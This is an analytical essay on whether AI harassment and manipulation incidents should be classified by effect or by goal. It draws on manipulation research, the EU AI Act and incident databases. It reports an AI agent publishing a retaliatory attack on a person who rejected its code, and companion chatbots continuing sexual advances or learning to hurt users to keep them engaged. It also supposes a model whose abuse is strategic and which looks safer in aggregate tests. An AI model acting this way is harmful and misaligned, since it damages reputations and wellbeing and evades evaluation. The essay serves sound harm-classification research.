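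The study covers research papers up to early 2024, and the platforms' private systems may do better. Language models can also use much more context than the older detectors could. But a better detector still needs to be given that context, because it is rarely clear from one short message why someone sent it.

Wang and colleagues define intent as the state of mind of an actual person, so when a chatbot starts the abuse, a detector may have no intent to find. Context would still help, because the rest of the conversation shows whether the user asked for the message and whether they had objected, which are both easier to establish than a state of mind. Wang and colleagues also suggest that platforms ask users about their purpose before they post. A company could adapt this for AI agents by making the operator approve any message that criticises a private individual by name, so that an operator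 who approved an attack could not later claim to be surprised by it.

### Manipulation as a parallel

Researchers have analyzed the choice between effect and goal in more detail for manipulation than for harassment. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four elements that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

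A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would earn it more reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect. If a path runs from an action through a person's mood or behaviour to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that mood or behaviour. A video recommender, for instance, might earn more reward by making its users' tastes more predictable. But an incentive doesn't prove that the system learned to act on it, since training may have been too short or the system too simple.

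Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent separately. They say a system intends a behaviour if observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that attributing this functional intent to a system is not a claim about its mind and does not excuse its designers. The definition is meant to distinguish a reliable pattern from a chance event.

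Defining manipulation can be difficult with or without intent. A definition that includes intent requires measuring it, and researchers have not agreed on a method or on how much evidence is enough. A definition that excludes intent may cover too much. During training, a system may try actions almost at random and once hit on something covert and harmful that would earn it reward. Calling this manipulation seems too strict if the system does not do it consistently.

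The parallel with harassment is imperfect because manipulation usually works only when people don't notice it, whereas the target of an insult normally notices it. Carroll and colleagues would use the term coercion for a threat that someone notices and does not accept. But the same dilemma about intent arises, and legal systems have resolved it differently. US rules on financial markets require manipulation to be intentional, while UK rules do not.

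The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems based on either their objective or their effect. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban uses the same wording for systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

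According to the Act's preamble, the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. In its guidelines on the bans, also from February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. A company therefore can't escape Article 5 just by showing that its staff meant well. The word "purposefully" still leaves room to argue about whether the technique itself was aimed at anything.

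Most insults would fall outside Article 5 because they don't change anyone's decisions. The contemptuous messages to the singer would be covered only if they had a further effect, such as pressuring her to cancel a tour. A companion chatbot that used cruelty to stop a lonely user from leaving would be more likely to be covered, provided the harm was significant.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will do much about such chatbots. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but a chatbot can worsen a user's state of mind through months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook thinks telling users they are talking to an AI system does not solve this, because the harm can happen even when they know. An effect-based rule can therefore miss serious harm if nobody adds up the small effects.

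### Five cases under both schemes

The table classifies five cases by effect and by goal, and gives the remedy that each classification suggests.

| Case | Effect | Goal | Remedy for the effect | Remedy for the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated billing threats to a former customer | Repeated threats, worry and lost time | To collect a debt she did not owe | Stop the letters and compensate her | Correct the billing error |
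| A companion chatbot's advances after "stop" | Repeated unwanted sexual messages | Unknown, but perhaps longer conversations or sales | Make a refusal end the advances | Change what the company rewards, if that is the cause |
| An agent's published attack | Lasting damage to a reputation | Perhaps to get its code accepted, or to retaliate | Take down the post and correct its errors | Prevent the agent from attacking people to get its way |
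| A campaign of insults that a user ordered | Repeated abuse, possibly fear | The user's wish to hurt the target | Block the messages | Suspend the user or call the police |
| One rude reply from a chatbot | Brief hurt | None that a single reply can establish | Apologise and watch for more | None yet |

Classifying the cases by effect puts the first four together, because each did more than ordinary harm to someone who had not agreed to it. The rude reply probably did too little harm to count. Only the campaign that a user ordered is clearly an attempt to hurt someone when the cases are classified by goal.

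Classification by goal and classification by effect differ most on the billing threats. Classified by goal, the threats look like an accounting error, and a company that treats them as one may keep correcting invoices while the threats continue. Lisa Ferguson's complaint against British Gas was mainly about the threats, and classification by effect would have put them first.

For the companion chatbot, the company needs both remedies at different times. It can immediately make the chatbot stop when users refuse, without knowing why it persists. But if the company rewards the chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot may learn to keep users by making them feel guilty instead, so a lasting fix requires finding the cause. Taking down an agent's post helps its target but doesn't protect the next person who refuses the agent's work. In the ordered campaign, blocking the messages may only send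 the user to another company's model.

Existing schemes also classify the agent's attack differently. Hoffmann's scheme would classify it as an unintentional failure of the system if nobody ordered it. Slattery and colleagues' scheme would classify it as an intentional act by an AI system if damage to the target was an expected result of pursuing the system's goal. A reader comparing the two databases could mistake these different definitions of intent for a disagreement among experts about the facts.

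### The errors of each approach

Classifying harm by effect alone groups accidents with strategies. Suppose two companion chatbots each upset a hundred users a week. The first has a software fault that cuts the friendly half of its replies, while the second insults users because it has learned that hurt users stay to argue. Their records of harm would look the same. Repairing the fault should solve the first problem, but the second chatbot may find a subtler way to hurt users once the company blocks its insults.

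Effects also depend on the target, since the attack that left Scott Shambaugh unafraid might have frightened someone else. Lawmakers often deal with this by asking how a reasonable person would react. Carroll and colleagues cite Willis's argument that such tests no longer work when software tailors an advertisement to one individual at one moment. A companion chatbot could use what a user has confided over months to find a remark that would hurt only that user. A fair test would have to be based on how a reasonable person with the same history would react to the remark.

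Harm can also be hard to assess. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rates each incident on 13 types of harm, including psychological harm, at five levels from negligible to catastrophic, according to its *AI Incident Tracker* page. In a pilot study of an earlier version with ten types of harm, two reviewers separately rated the same ten incidents. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

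The language models in the pilot had the least difficulty with the causal categories, which include intent, but this doesn't mean that intent is easier to establish than harm. The causal score also included timing, which is easy to classify because nearly all incidents happen after release. The reviewers could also agree about what a news report implied even if the report was wrong, and the sample was very small. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an effect-based scheme would spare people difficult judgments.

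Effect-based records also miss failed attempts. Atherton and McGregor count near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If an agent writes a threat and its own safety filter blocks it, the event would usually not count as an incident. Yet the blocked threat could be the best available evidence that the agent uses fear to get its way. Developers should record and study these attempts, even though a public database of harm has good reason to leave them out.

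Classifying by goal alone has the opposite fault, because it ignores harm that no person or system aimed to cause. A broken stop phrase can expose thousands of users to unwanted sexual messages without any hostile goal. The most accurate entry in a record of goals alone would be "none", which would leave out the users who need help.

Classifying harm by goal also requires evidence that outsiders seldom have. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let independent researchers examine their deployed systems, and that a finding of manipulation would damage the companies' reputations. Researchers can test a chatbot with simulated users, but these may not behave like lonely or frightened people. The company has the logs and can run the behavioural tests for intent, but it may not want to know the results.

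Under Hoffmann's rule, a borderline case counts as unintentional until someone shows otherwise. This is a reasonable way to avoid false accusations, but it tends to favour the company when evidence is missing, and a company that keeps poor records could appear to have only accidents. "Unknown" would be a more accurate label for cases that lack evidence.

Which error matters more depends on what the classification is for. A moderator deciding whether to stop messages should act on the effect, because the target needs relief whether or not the sender had a goal. Someone deciding whether to release a new model has more reason to worry about mistaking a strategy for an accident, since a strategy can reappear in situations nobody tested.

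### Recording effect and goal separately

A database can avoid choosing between effect and goal by recording them in separate fields. The MIT tracker already does much of this, since it rates the harm on one scale and labels the intent on another. What it lacks is a way to show whose intent the label describes and how good the evidence is. A fuller record of possible harassment could contain:

- what the system sent, to whom, how many times and after what objections
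- how the messages affected the target, and how a reasonable person in the same position would have reacted
- what the system, the user, the operator and the company were each trying to achieve, with the evidence for each answer and "unknown" as an option

The number of messages needs its own entry because a count of incidents would not show it. Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to record a separate incident for every post in a campaign, so a hundred messages to one singer could appear as a single incident.

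For the attack on Shambaugh, the entry on effect would describe the damage to his reputation and note that he was not afraid. The entry on the agent would cite its notes about a "counterattack", and the entry on the operator would include a denial that nobody has been able to verify. If someone later found a message ordering the attack, an editor could update the entry on the operator without changing the entry on effect.

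One objection is that most reports contain too little information to complete such a form. But investigators can see from an entry marked "unknown" which logs to request, whereas a forced choice between "intentional" and "unintentional" hides the fact that information is missing. A more serious objection is that recording the system's goal may encourage people to blame the software instead of the company. Recording the company's aims and precautions next to it would reduce that risk, though journalists might still quote only the entry about the system.

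Testers could make the same separation by measuring both how often a model sends abusive messages overall and whether it does so more often when someone's distress would help it finish a task. Suppose one model is abusive in 1% of test conversations, whatever the circumstances. Another is abusive only when distress would help it, and then 20% of the time. If distress would help in one test conversation out of a hundred, the second model's overall rate is 0.2%. A tester who looked only at the overall rates would judge the second model five times safer than the first and miss that its abuse occurs only when distress would help it finish a task.
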